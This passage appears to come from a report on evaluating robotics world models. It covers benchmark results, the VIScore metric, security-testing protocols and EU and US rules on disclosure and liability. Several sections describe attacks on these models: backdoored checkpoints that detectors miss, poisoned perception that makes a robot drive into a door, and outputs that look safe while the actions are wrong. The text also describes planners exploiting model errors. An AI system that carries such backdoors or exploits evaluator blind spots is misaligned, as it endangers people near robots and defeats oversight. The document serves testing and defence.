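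Closed-loop success is closest to what users care about, but it measures the controller as well as the model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring plans by the predicted state at the end of the full horizon can make a model look worse than it is, because the robot replans before it carries out the last steps. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the steps it does carry out repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. A user who saw a low success rate could therefore replace the model when the fault was in how the planner scored plans.

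*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents. Of these, 113 score closed-loop success, 43 score open-loop prediction or generation, and only 4 link prediction to action. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare world models with policies that go straight from images and instructions to actions, so a high success rate on most of the others doesn't show that a world model helped.

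### What recent benchmarks found

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video generators help an agent choose what to do. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan with the best predicted result. It then observes the new scene and repeats the process. Some generators take text and others take camera paths or low-level commands, so the benchmark translates each plan into the form the model accepts.

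The benchmark has four simulated tasks: recognising a partly hidden object, navigating to the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows results on the first two for agents that use the same vision-language model to propose plans.

| World model | Parameters | Recognition | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | 35.4% |
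| NWM | 1 billion | 57.4% | 40.3% |
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| LTX-Video | 2 billion | 56.1% | 36.8% |
| Hunyuan | 13 billion | 57.7% | 36.1% |

Every model helped, but the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than one about a ninth of its size. Runway Gen4, a proprietary model, had the highest recognition score that Zhang and colleagues highlight, at 64.8%. With 551 episodes, that gain over the 50.3% baseline is too large to be due to chance. The navigation gains are less certain, since the difference between 35.4% and 40.3% is seven episodes out of 144.

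Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual quality doesn't guarantee success and that controllability, or how well the video follows the commanded action, matters more. They also found further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. This is encouraging for users who can't afford to train a large model but can record their own robot. The results predate Cosmos 3, so they provide little evidence about the best generators now available.

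Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, compared 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot. They scored the models' videos on 16 measures and tested the models in three practical roles:

- As a data generator, the model produces videos, a second model works out the actions in them, and the researchers measure how much this extra data improves a robot policy.
- As a policy evaluator, the model simulates policies of varying ability, and the researchers compare the success rates with those from a conventional simulator.
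- As a planner, the model predicts future frames, a second model converts them into actions, and the simulated robot carries them out.

The benchmark that introduced EWMScore, an overall score for world models, found a large gap between how good the models' videos looked and how useful the models were. EWMScore agreed well with the judgements of 70 people who assessed 3,500 videos. But it averages only the benchmark's 16 video measures, so this agreement doesn't make it a measure of usefulness for control.

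The average also gives each measure the same weight. A model that scored zero for the accuracy of the arm's path would lose at most 100/16, or about 6 points out of 100. One measure, called "action following", rewards a model for producing different videos from different instructions, so a model could score well on it even if every video was wrong.

Several measures use Qwen3-VL as the judge. They may be less reliable for testing Cosmos3-Nano, because its main network started from Qwen3-VL's weights and the judge and the model might share a blind spot. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the general point that evaluation results are less useful if the evaluator isn't sufficiently independent of the system under test.

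*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, recommends checking whether a model preserves the ranking and value of different policies. *ProWorld* (2026) reports such a test against real robots, comparing the success rate inside each world model with the real one for 12 combinations of policy and task. A Pearson correlation of 1 between the two rates would indicate a perfect linear relationship.

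| World model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |

These results come from ProWorld's own developers and cover only 12 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos3-Nano. ProWorld is probably better on these tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

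A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias. The best-fitting line for ProWorld was:

$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.53$

By this formula, a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 11% of the time. Before the developers added examples of failure to the training data, the figure was about 18%. So the model may be good enough to choose between two policies, but a user shouldn't take its success rates at face value, particularly for poor policies.

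A world model can produce realistic video and still get a robot arm's motion wrong. On video measures like those in WorldArena, Ctrl-World scored 93 out of 100 for depth accuracy and 93 for similarity to real video, but 48 for the accuracy of the arm's path. A user who looked only at the first two scores would not have expected the correlation of 0.33 in the policy test, although *ProWorld* may not have used the same scenes for the video scores and that test.

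### What VIScore measures

Closed-loop tests take time, so researchers have looked for a quicker measure that predicts their results. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, propose one for small latent models such as LeWorldModel. It multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1:

$\text{VIScore} = \text{erf}\left(\frac{d_{\text{tol}}}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{roll}}}\right) \times \min\left(\frac{m}{82}, 1\right) \times (1 - \hat{p})$

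The first factor, veracity, compares the error at the end of a rollout, $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$, with the error the task can tolerate, $d_{\text{tol}}$. It uses the function erf, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Veracity is 0.38 when the error equals the tolerance and 0.68 when the error is half the tolerance. The same prediction error can therefore be acceptable for crossing a room but far too large for inserting a plug.

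The second factor, influence, measures how many distinguishable futures the robot's actions can produce in the model, given the model's prediction error. Wu and colleagues express this quantity, $m$, in nats, a unit of information, and cap it at 82 because further increases had little connection with success.

The third factor, sobriety, tests whether a planner can exploit the model's errors. Wu and colleagues take 64 moments from recordings of an expert and set the goal to wherever the expert ended up. They then search for an action that the model predicts would get closer to that goal than the expert's action. In the gripper example, the expert's action A took the gripper to 8, so 8 is the goal. If the model predicts 7.5 for A and 8 for B, the search picks B, although B would really stop at 5. The score $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of moments where the search finds such an action, however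 small the predicted improvement.

Wu and colleagues tested whether VIScore ranks checkpoints in the same order as their planning success. The table gives the rank correlation over all the tasks they included. It also gives the error, in percentage points, from estimating success rates with VIScore and from guessing the same rate every time.

| Checkpoints | Number | Rank correlation | Error using VIScore | Error from a constant guess |
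|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the score | 137 | 0.88 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| From new training runs | 103 | 0.91 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| From four other methods | 23 | 0.75 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| From an unseen maze task | 20 | 0.87 | 11.5 | 41.7 |

The project's Hugging Face page, *VIScore*, lists an overall correlation of 0.90, which doesn't appear in the paper. The page also lists 0.82 for empowerment, the uncapped version of the second factor, while the paper gives 0.40 and 0.49 for the first two groups. The page's headline figures probably come from an earlier analysis because, according to the page, the researchers have since regrouped the checkpoints. For someone who downloads a model of a different design, 0.75 is the most relevant figure.

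Even that figure leaves out Cube, the task in which an arm has to grip a block. The omission is important because much of what people want robot arms to do involves gripping things. On Cube, VIScore's correlation with success among the development checkpoints was −0.29. Wu and colleagues exclude the task from the overall results because its success rates varied too little to rank the checkpoints reliably. They also explain that success depends on whether the gripper closes on the block, an abrupt event that none of the three factors measures.

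The first two groups also contain checkpoints from every stage of training, whereas users normally choose among finished models. Telling a half-trained model from a finished one is fairly easy. In one earlier group, the finished checkpoints had success rates too similar to tell them apart, according to the Hugging Face page.

VIScore takes about seven seconds per checkpoint on one H100. A planning test of 50 episodes takes at least 20 times as long, or a little over two minutes. The time saved matters to a developer scoring hundreds of checkpoints, but a user with one downloaded model and a simulator can run the planning test. The saving would be much greater if the planning test ran on a physical robot. But VIScore needs recorded episodes with actions, plus physical measurements to work out the tolerance. Wu and colleagues used 300 episodes from the training data, which an outside user might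 have to request from the publisher.

The score is meant as a diagnostic, and a high value doesn't guarantee success. It uses recordings without triggers, so it doesn't test for backdoors. The released checkpoints are pickle files, which users should load in an isolated environment.

The paper's planning results also show that a short test can easily mislead. With the goal 50 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 57% of Push-T episodes on the usual set of test goals, but in only 44% on three new sets. The success rate in a single 50-episode test has a standard deviation of about six points. Goal distance had an even larger effect. On the new sets, success fell from 91% with the goal 25 steps away to 21% at 75 steps, so the 25-step result would be of very little use to someone whose task takes 75 steps.

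### When the model wrongly predicts safety

Some robots use a world model to check whether actions proposed by another system are safe. The model predicts the result of an action, and the robot goes ahead only if the prediction looks safe. Liu and colleagues describe a possible failure in which someone puts a sticker near a glass door, distorting what a mobile robot detects. The model predicts three seconds of clear floor, so the robot drives into the door.

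The poisoned driving model that erased the yellow delivery rider and planned to keep going is a hypothetical example, but it closely resembles a measured case.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often a system predicts that an action is safe and the action turns out to be unsafe. They found no public benchmark that records the information needed to calculate this. The result also depends on the denominator. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 actions in a simulator, of which 50 are unsafe. It approves 900, including 10 of the unsafe ones:

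$\frac{10}{900} \approx 1.1\% \qquad \frac{10}{50} = 20\%$

A checker can miss one in five unsafe actions even though only 1.1% of the actions it approves are unsafe, and a publisher could truthfully advertise only the 1.1%. Measuring the share of unsafe actions missed usually requires a simulator, because on a real robot nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

Their protocol for security tests has four steps:

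1. State where the attack enters the system and what it corrupts, such as the current state or the predicted dynamics.
2. For each episode under attack, record the prediction, the safety decision and what the robot did.
3. Search for attacks that adapt to the robot's position, the lighting and the model's uncertainty, instead of using a fixed set.
4. Continue the test after the attack ends, and measure how long the system takes to detect the problem and recover.

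The second step would help an investigator distinguish two faults. In the driving example, the prediction was wrong. Liu and colleagues also describe an attack on models that output both predictions and actions, in which the predicted future looks normal but the action is wrong. NVIDIA's robot policy based on Cosmos3-Nano outputs actions directly, so a user who inspected only predicted video could miss such a fault.

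This is a protocol rather than a finished benchmark. Liu and colleagues found no reusable security benchmark for compromised training or for predictions under attack. They also note that nobody has published a standard collection of backdoored checkpoints for comparing scanners.

*Towards Safe World Models* separates evidence about the model, its planning, the system's behaviour and its operation in practice. In its example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. The model loses track of the obstacle, the planner chooses the blocked path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. A prediction test might reveal the first fault but would not detect the delay, which could cause a collision even with a perfect model.

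### Parmar's checklist

Parmar offers users something more concrete, a checklist with numerical pass marks. One of them uses an amplification ratio, which measures how strongly a brief disturbance affects later latent states:

$A_k = \frac{E_k^{\text{WM}}}{E_k^{\text{ss}}}$

The tester computes a ratio. For the numerator, the tester slightly changes the first observation and measures how far the world model's latent state has shifted after $k$ steps. For the denominator, the tester makes an equally large change to the observation at step $k$ and measures the shift in a model without memory. A ratio above 1 means that the earlier change has a larger effect through memory than a new change has without it.

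Parmar measured the ratio in three set-ups.

| Set-up | Step 1 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network with random weights | 2.26 | 0.000126 |
| Similar network with random sampling in its latent state | 0.65 | About 0.02 to 0.08 |
| DreamerV3 debugging checkpoint with dummy images | 0.026 | 0.000239 |

The checklist requires a ratio below 5 at step 10. Before Parmar hardened it, the first network already passed by a factor of about 40,000. Hardening cut its step-10 ratio by 85%, but the test result is the same before and after. The other two set-ups also pass easily. So would a model that forgot each observation immediately, even though it might be useless for a task that needs memory.

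The size of the disturbance is another problem. Parmar's network receives 32 numbers, and he limits the total change to 0.05, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading the same total evenly would change each number by about 0.00013. An ordinary 8-bit image file couldn't store that change, which is roughly a thirtieth of its smallest step. The limit would allow a larger change to a few pixels, but not a visible red patch.

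It is also unclear how the ratio relates to harm. In the first network, the disturbance changed total reward over 30 steps by less than 0.2%. Parmar warns readers not to apply that network's ratio to full-scale models, and calls the pass marks "indicative starting points". A more useful pass mark would be based on several sound models of the same design and would limit how much a disturbance can change the chosen action.

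Some of the other criteria need clearer definitions too:

- Zero detected backdoors means little if the detector doesn't work on world models. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that the checklist suggests, did almost nothing against the backdoor in DreamerV3.
- Fewer than 1% of rollouts may exceed an uncertainty limit without human review. LeWorldModel's planner can compare 9,000 rollouts for one decision, so this would allow about 90 unreviewed rollouts each time. The rule makes more sense if it covers only the plans that the robot carries out.
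- In safety-critical settings, fewer than 0.1% may violate a constraint. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 0.1% of decisions is 36 an hour. If the unit is a whole task, a user would need about 3,000 tasks without a violation to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

The less mathematical items are more useful as they stand, and none of them depends on a reliable backdoor detector. Parmar asks users to identify every component from the encoder to the controller, name someone responsible for each, define when the system should fall back to a safer mode, and require confirmation before irreversible actions.

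### Tests for two users

A company might want to use a downloaded world model to plan a robot arm's movements. No benchmark covers everything the company needs to know, but it could combine existing tests in roughly this order.

| Test for planning | Publisher's help | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature, then load the files in an isolated environment | Needed for the signature | Good evidence that verification catches altered files, but it doesn't test behaviour |
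| Command one small movement of each joint and compare the prediction with a recording | Useful for units and frame rate | World-in-World's finding that controllability matters more than appearance |
| Roll the model out on new recordings and compare its error with the task's tolerance | Not needed | In simulation, the veracity factor alone had a correlation of 0.81 with success on new training runs |
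| Search for actions that the model rates above the recorded ones, and try them in a simulator | Not needed | Sobriety alone had a correlation of 0.89 on the development checkpoints, excluding gripping |
| Run the complete system in a simulator, with new goals and realistic task lengths | Reference scores would help | Direct measurement, but only for the simulated conditions |
| Repeat with patches, unusual objects and changed lighting, and record predictions beside outcomes | Not needed | Liu and colleagues' proposal, which can't rule out an untried trigger |
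| Run the arm slowly, with separate limits on speed and force | Not needed | Direct measurement on the real robot |

The simulator runs should include a few hundred episodes. At a success rate of about 80%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points with 50 episodes and two with 400. The company should also use the planner it intends to deploy, because a different one may exploit different errors. For example, VIScore's overall correlation with success was between 0.81 and 0.87 for four planners, but 0.51 and 0.12 for two others.

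If the company then fine-tunes the model, it should repeat every test that follows the signature check. The early tests take little effort and can catch a fault such as moving the wrong joint without running 400 episodes.

A second company that wants to generate training video can share the file check, but it must also find out whether a policy trained on the videos learns the right movements.

| Test for generating video | Publisher's help | What supports it |
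|---|---|---|
| Verify the generator and store its root hash with every clip | Needed for the signature | Liu and colleagues' advice to record where generated data came from |
| Film new scenes for testing | Needed only to show that older footage wasn't in the training data | Reasoning: a model may reproduce footage it has already trained on |
| Give different commands from one starting image and compare object movements with recordings | Useful for the action format | World-in-World's finding on controllability |
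| Recover the actions from generated clips and run them in a simulator | Not needed | Rathbun and colleagues' action-recovery model performed poorly on new scenes |
| Train one policy with the generated clips and another without them, then compare both | Not needed | Direct measurement, and the method WorldArena uses |
| Test the finished policy with unfamiliar objects and camera positions | Not needed | A changed camera position made one attack on generated video more successful |

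Comparing two policies is the most informative test here, but the company should count dangerous actions separately from completed tasks. Synthetic clips might raise the average success rate from 80% to 85% but also teach the arm to swing through the space where a person stands, and the success rate would show only the improvement.

Both companies have the weights, so they can run most of these tests without the publisher's permission. A publisher could help most by providing scores from several sound models of the same design. For LeWorldModel, that would take a few hours of computing per model. NVIDIA is unlikely to train Cosmos several times for this, so users of the largest models will have to judge a single checkpoint without knowing how much scores vary among sound models.

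## Who is legally responsible for disclosure and checking?

Users still depend on the publisher to tell them how it made a world model. Suppose a company in the EU downloads Cosmos3-Nano, which NVIDIA publishes from the United States. The company fine-tunes the model on recordings of its own robot arm and sells the arm to factories. Under EU law, the company is mostly responsible for checking that the arm is safe. NVIDIA mainly has to provide documents, but it probably doesn't have to give the company the most helpful one because it released the model openly.

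### When is a world model "general-purpose"?

The EU's AI Act places duties on publishers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

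Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For Cosmos3-Nano, with 16 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives:

$6 \times (16 \times 10^9) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24}$

The true figure is lower if some tokens pass through only part of the network, but it would have to be 32 times lower to fall below the threshold. The model also generates video and answers questions in text, so it is probably general-purpose.

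The AI Act's model rules probably don't cover V-JEPA 2's encoder. Its training took the equivalent of seven years on one A100, which is at most about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and it outputs latent states instead of text or video. The Commission also gives the example of a model trained specifically on physical systems, which falls outside the rules even at $10^{24}$ operations if it can't generate language, or images or video from text. The rules therefore cover the large video generators but not most latent models, although latent models are harder for outsiders to inspect.

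A model that passes the test still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and NVIDIA could try to argue that simulating robots is a narrow task. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

### What the publisher has to disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the publisher of a new general-purpose model has had to produce four things:

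- technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation, for authorities that ask for it
- documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the training content

The duties apply to NVIDIA wherever it is based, because the Commission treats uploading a model to a public hub as placing it on the EU market. The uploader, not the hub, has the duties. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as the first Cosmos family, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

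A publisher that releases a model openly does not have to write technical documentation for authorities or integration documentation for other companies. To qualify, the publisher must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without charge, and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. Cosmos 3's licence, OpenMDW-1.1, appears to meet the licensing conditions. If it does, these rules do not require NVIDIA to give the robot maker integration documentation, and anything useful on the model card is there by NVIDIA's choice.

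The rationale for this exemption is that open weights already make a model transparent. This reasoning doesn't suit world models well, because their parameters don't show which grippers were in the training footage. The European Commission acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about training data, so open publishers must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. But the summary can mention robot videos without giving any camera positions.

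A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when cumulative training exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. By the same rule of thumb, Cosmos3-Super took about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$, but including the training of earlier models whose weights NVIDIA reused could bring the total closer to the threshold or past it. Above the threshold, NVIDIA would owe full documentation, model evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Whether users of a large open world model are entitled to documentation could therefore depend on how regulators count the operations.

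### Does fine-tuning make the robot maker a publisher?

A robot maker that fine-tunes Cosmos3-Nano would almost certainly not become the legal provider of the modified model. The Commission's rough threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the robot maker trains all of Cosmos3-Nano's parameters, it would need about 11 trillion tokens to reach that. Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens, as NVIDIA did to specialise Cosmos3-Super, would be about 0.15% of the original training. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications shouldn't have to bear all the obligations.

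If the publisher doesn't disclose how much compute it used for training and the fine-tuner can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of $10^{23}$ operations. A fine-tuner would reach that with about 350 billion tokens on a model of Cosmos3-Nano's size, instead of 11 trillion, and so can take on duties because the publisher withheld the figure. Those duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training and summarising the new data.

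A publisher can also shift its duties to another company by first releasing a model outside the EU and clearly forbidding its use in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, and would have to document training it never saw.

### Rules for the finished robot

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The arm's world model could be one if its failure would endanger people and if the machinery rules require an outside body to assess it. The machinery rules require this assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether a model with fixed parameters fits that description. If conventional limits on speed and force keep people safe whatever the model predicts, the company could also argue that the model isn't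 a safety component.

Most of the AI Act's requirements would not apply directly even to a high-risk robot arm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a group of products that mainly follow their own safety laws. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, training data, documentation, quality management and incident reporting. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

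The robot maker may lose its right to information from suppliers in this move. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will provide. The Omnibus does not list Article 25 among the articles that the new machinery requirements must reflect. Unless the Commission adds a similar requirement, the robot maker will have to meet requirements on training data without a matching right to information from NVIDIA.

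A surgical robot would be different, because medical devices stay under the AI Act. If the robot is high-risk, Article 25(4) will apply to it from 2 August 2028. (For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some in critical infrastructure, the date is 2 December 2027.) Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Meta would therefore probably not need an agreement with the surgical company covering V-JEPA 2, but NVIDIA would need one covering Cosmos 3, even though both models are free to download. The European Union also made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

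The rest of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The robot maker must assess the arm's risks, show that the arm meets the safety requirements and keep a technical file. The regulation covers software with a safety function. It doesn't mention model weights, but software that plans an arm's movements would be hard to assess without them. The arm must also record changes to software that matters for safety, and a signed manifest of the model's files would make these changes easier to identify.

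### Checking components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks, as most factory robots do. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

From that date, the robot maker must exercise "due diligence" so that third-party components don't compromise the arm's security. This requirement covers open-source components whose developers have no duties under the Act. Suggested checks include looking at a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases and running extra security tests. The robot maker must also list at least the main software components in a bill of materials.

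The Act defines software as computer code, which leaves the status of weights unclear. Weights are numbers, not code in the usual sense, though the arm can't work without them. The safer reading for the company is that a backdoor in the weights compromises the arm's security, so due diligence must cover them. But the suggested checks suit ordinary software better. A vulnerability database is unlikely to list a backdoor that nobody has found, and a bill of materials could list the program that loads the model but omit Qwen3-VL.

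### Who pays when the arm injures someone?

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect makes a robot arm swing into a worker, the worker can claim compensation from the robot's manufacturer.

The worker may also be able to claim from NVIDIA. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. Components can be intangible, which probably includes weights, although the directive doesn't name them. NVIDIA could argue that the robot maker's design or fine-tuning caused the defect, or that the model falls under the directive's exclusion for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory would have a good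 chance of relying on that exclusion, but the argument would be weaker for a company that gives away models and sells the processors that run them.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale, unless national law removes this defence. The robot maker might raise this defence because no scanner reliably finds backdoors in world models. But it would probably fail if a known method, such as testing the arm with unusual objects in view, would have exposed the defect.

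Once the worker's claim is plausible, the directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This disclosure rule is stronger than any the robot maker could use before buying or downloading a model, but it helps only after somebody has been hurt.

### Which rules require evidence?

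The EU rules differ in whether they accept a company's description of its work or require something that others can check.

| Rule | Who must act | What satisfies it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, training summary and copyright policy | Publisher of a general-purpose model | A statement | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, model documentation | The same, unless the release is open and the model poses no systemic risk | Mostly a statement, which authorities can request | 2 August 2025 |
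| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers | A contract, which may include access for testing | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Robot maker | Evidence, in a risk assessment and technical file | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Robot maker | Evidence of checks on components | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
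| Product Liability Directive | Robot maker, and perhaps the publisher | Evidence in court | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

The party that trained the model can mostly comply with the law by making statements, but the party that downloaded it has to produce evidence. None of these rules requires the publisher to prove to a downstream user that a checkpoint came from the described training.

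### The United States

If the company also sold its arm in the United States, no general federal law would require NVIDIA to document the model for it. In its voluntary guidance on generative AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "value chain and component integration" as a risk, which includes poorly vetted suppliers and untraceable components. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, adds that NIST wrote the guidance mainly with language models in mind, not models whose predictions drive physical decisions.

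Factory robots have no dedicated federal safety standard. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. This duty falls on the factory, not on NVIDIA. An injured worker could sue a component supplier under state law, but courts haven't settled whether model weights count as a product.

Cars are subject to stricter rules. Federal regulators can require recalls of defective vehicles and equipment, and they treat software as equipment. They could use this power against a company that supplies a driving model, though they are more likely to target the carmaker.

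One federal rule does make carmakers look into where software came from. From model year 2027, the Commerce Department bars the sale of connected passenger vehicles whose automated-driving software comes from suppliers with specified links to China or Russia. Carmakers must declare that they comply and keep supporting records. The rule exempts most open-source software, as well as software finished before 17 March 2026 that such suppliers no longer maintain. It probably wouldn't apply to weights that a driving model inherited from Qwen3-VL, but it might apply to those from a newer Chinese base model. Because the rule concerns who supplied the software, it wouldn't keep out a faulty model from an American publisher.

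### Proposals for world models

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* proposes that companies divide responsibilities by contract before a robot goes into use. The contracts would cover access for testing, technical documentation, preservation of evidence, notice of updates, cooperation after accidents, and authority to suspend the robot's operation. Whoever deploys the robot would still have to understand the whole system and decide whether its risks are acceptable.

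The framework is voluntary and is written for robot makers that can negotiate a contract, but a company that downloads Cosmos3-Nano accepts a standard licence. Notifying robot makers of updates would be an inexpensive first step. It would be useful because NVIDIA has already replaced the generator in Cosmos3-Edge without changing the model's name.

Tran, writing for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, offers policymakers questions rather than formal recommendations. She points out that the US Defense Department's rules for testing AI-enabled systems don't cover whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy. The robot maker has the same problem if it trains a controller inside a faulty model.

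Tran also expects some faults in world models to appear only after deployment. If so, regulators might rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability, or require safeguards such as a monitor that can override the robot. These measures don't depend on the publisher's cooperation. But a recall comes too late for the first person injured, and it works only if companies know which products contain the faulty checkpoint.

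### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Schnurr (2026) writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers covered by Article 25(4) worry about trade secrets and about duties whose limits they can't predict. If the demands seem excessive, they may refuse to supply makers of high-risk products, and patients could miss out on useful medical systems. Yet those makers can't comply with the law or manage risks without information from their suppliers. Schnurr favours flexible principles with worked examples, and warns against extending rules for high-risk products to every AI component. His paper appeared in a think tank's series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

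Copyright gives publishers another reason to be cautious about releasing a complete list of training videos, because the list would help rights holders decide whether to sue. That legal risk is real, but it isn't a strong argument against disclosure if the publisher had no right to use the videos.

A better argument is that a small laboratory might stop openly publishing models like LeWorldModel if it had to answer questions from every company that used them, since it gains little from the robots those companies build. In *Recital 89* of the AI Act, legislators only encourage developers of open components to write model cards and data sheets. It's hard to apply this argument to a company that can train a model on a thousand processors.

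The robot maker complains that it must defend the arm to regulators, and perhaps in court, without access to the most important facts about the model's training, which stay with NVIDIA.

But much of what the robot maker needs, such as action units, frame rates, known failures and the controllers used in tests, reveals little about the training footage. The Omnibus already requires something similar when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty covers complete AI systems, so a bare checkpoint may fall outside it. Extending the duty to large publishers of world models would help robot makers without exposing a list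 of training videos.

Mandatory disclosure would do less about hidden faults, because a publisher could conceal a backdoor or, as with signing, not know about it.
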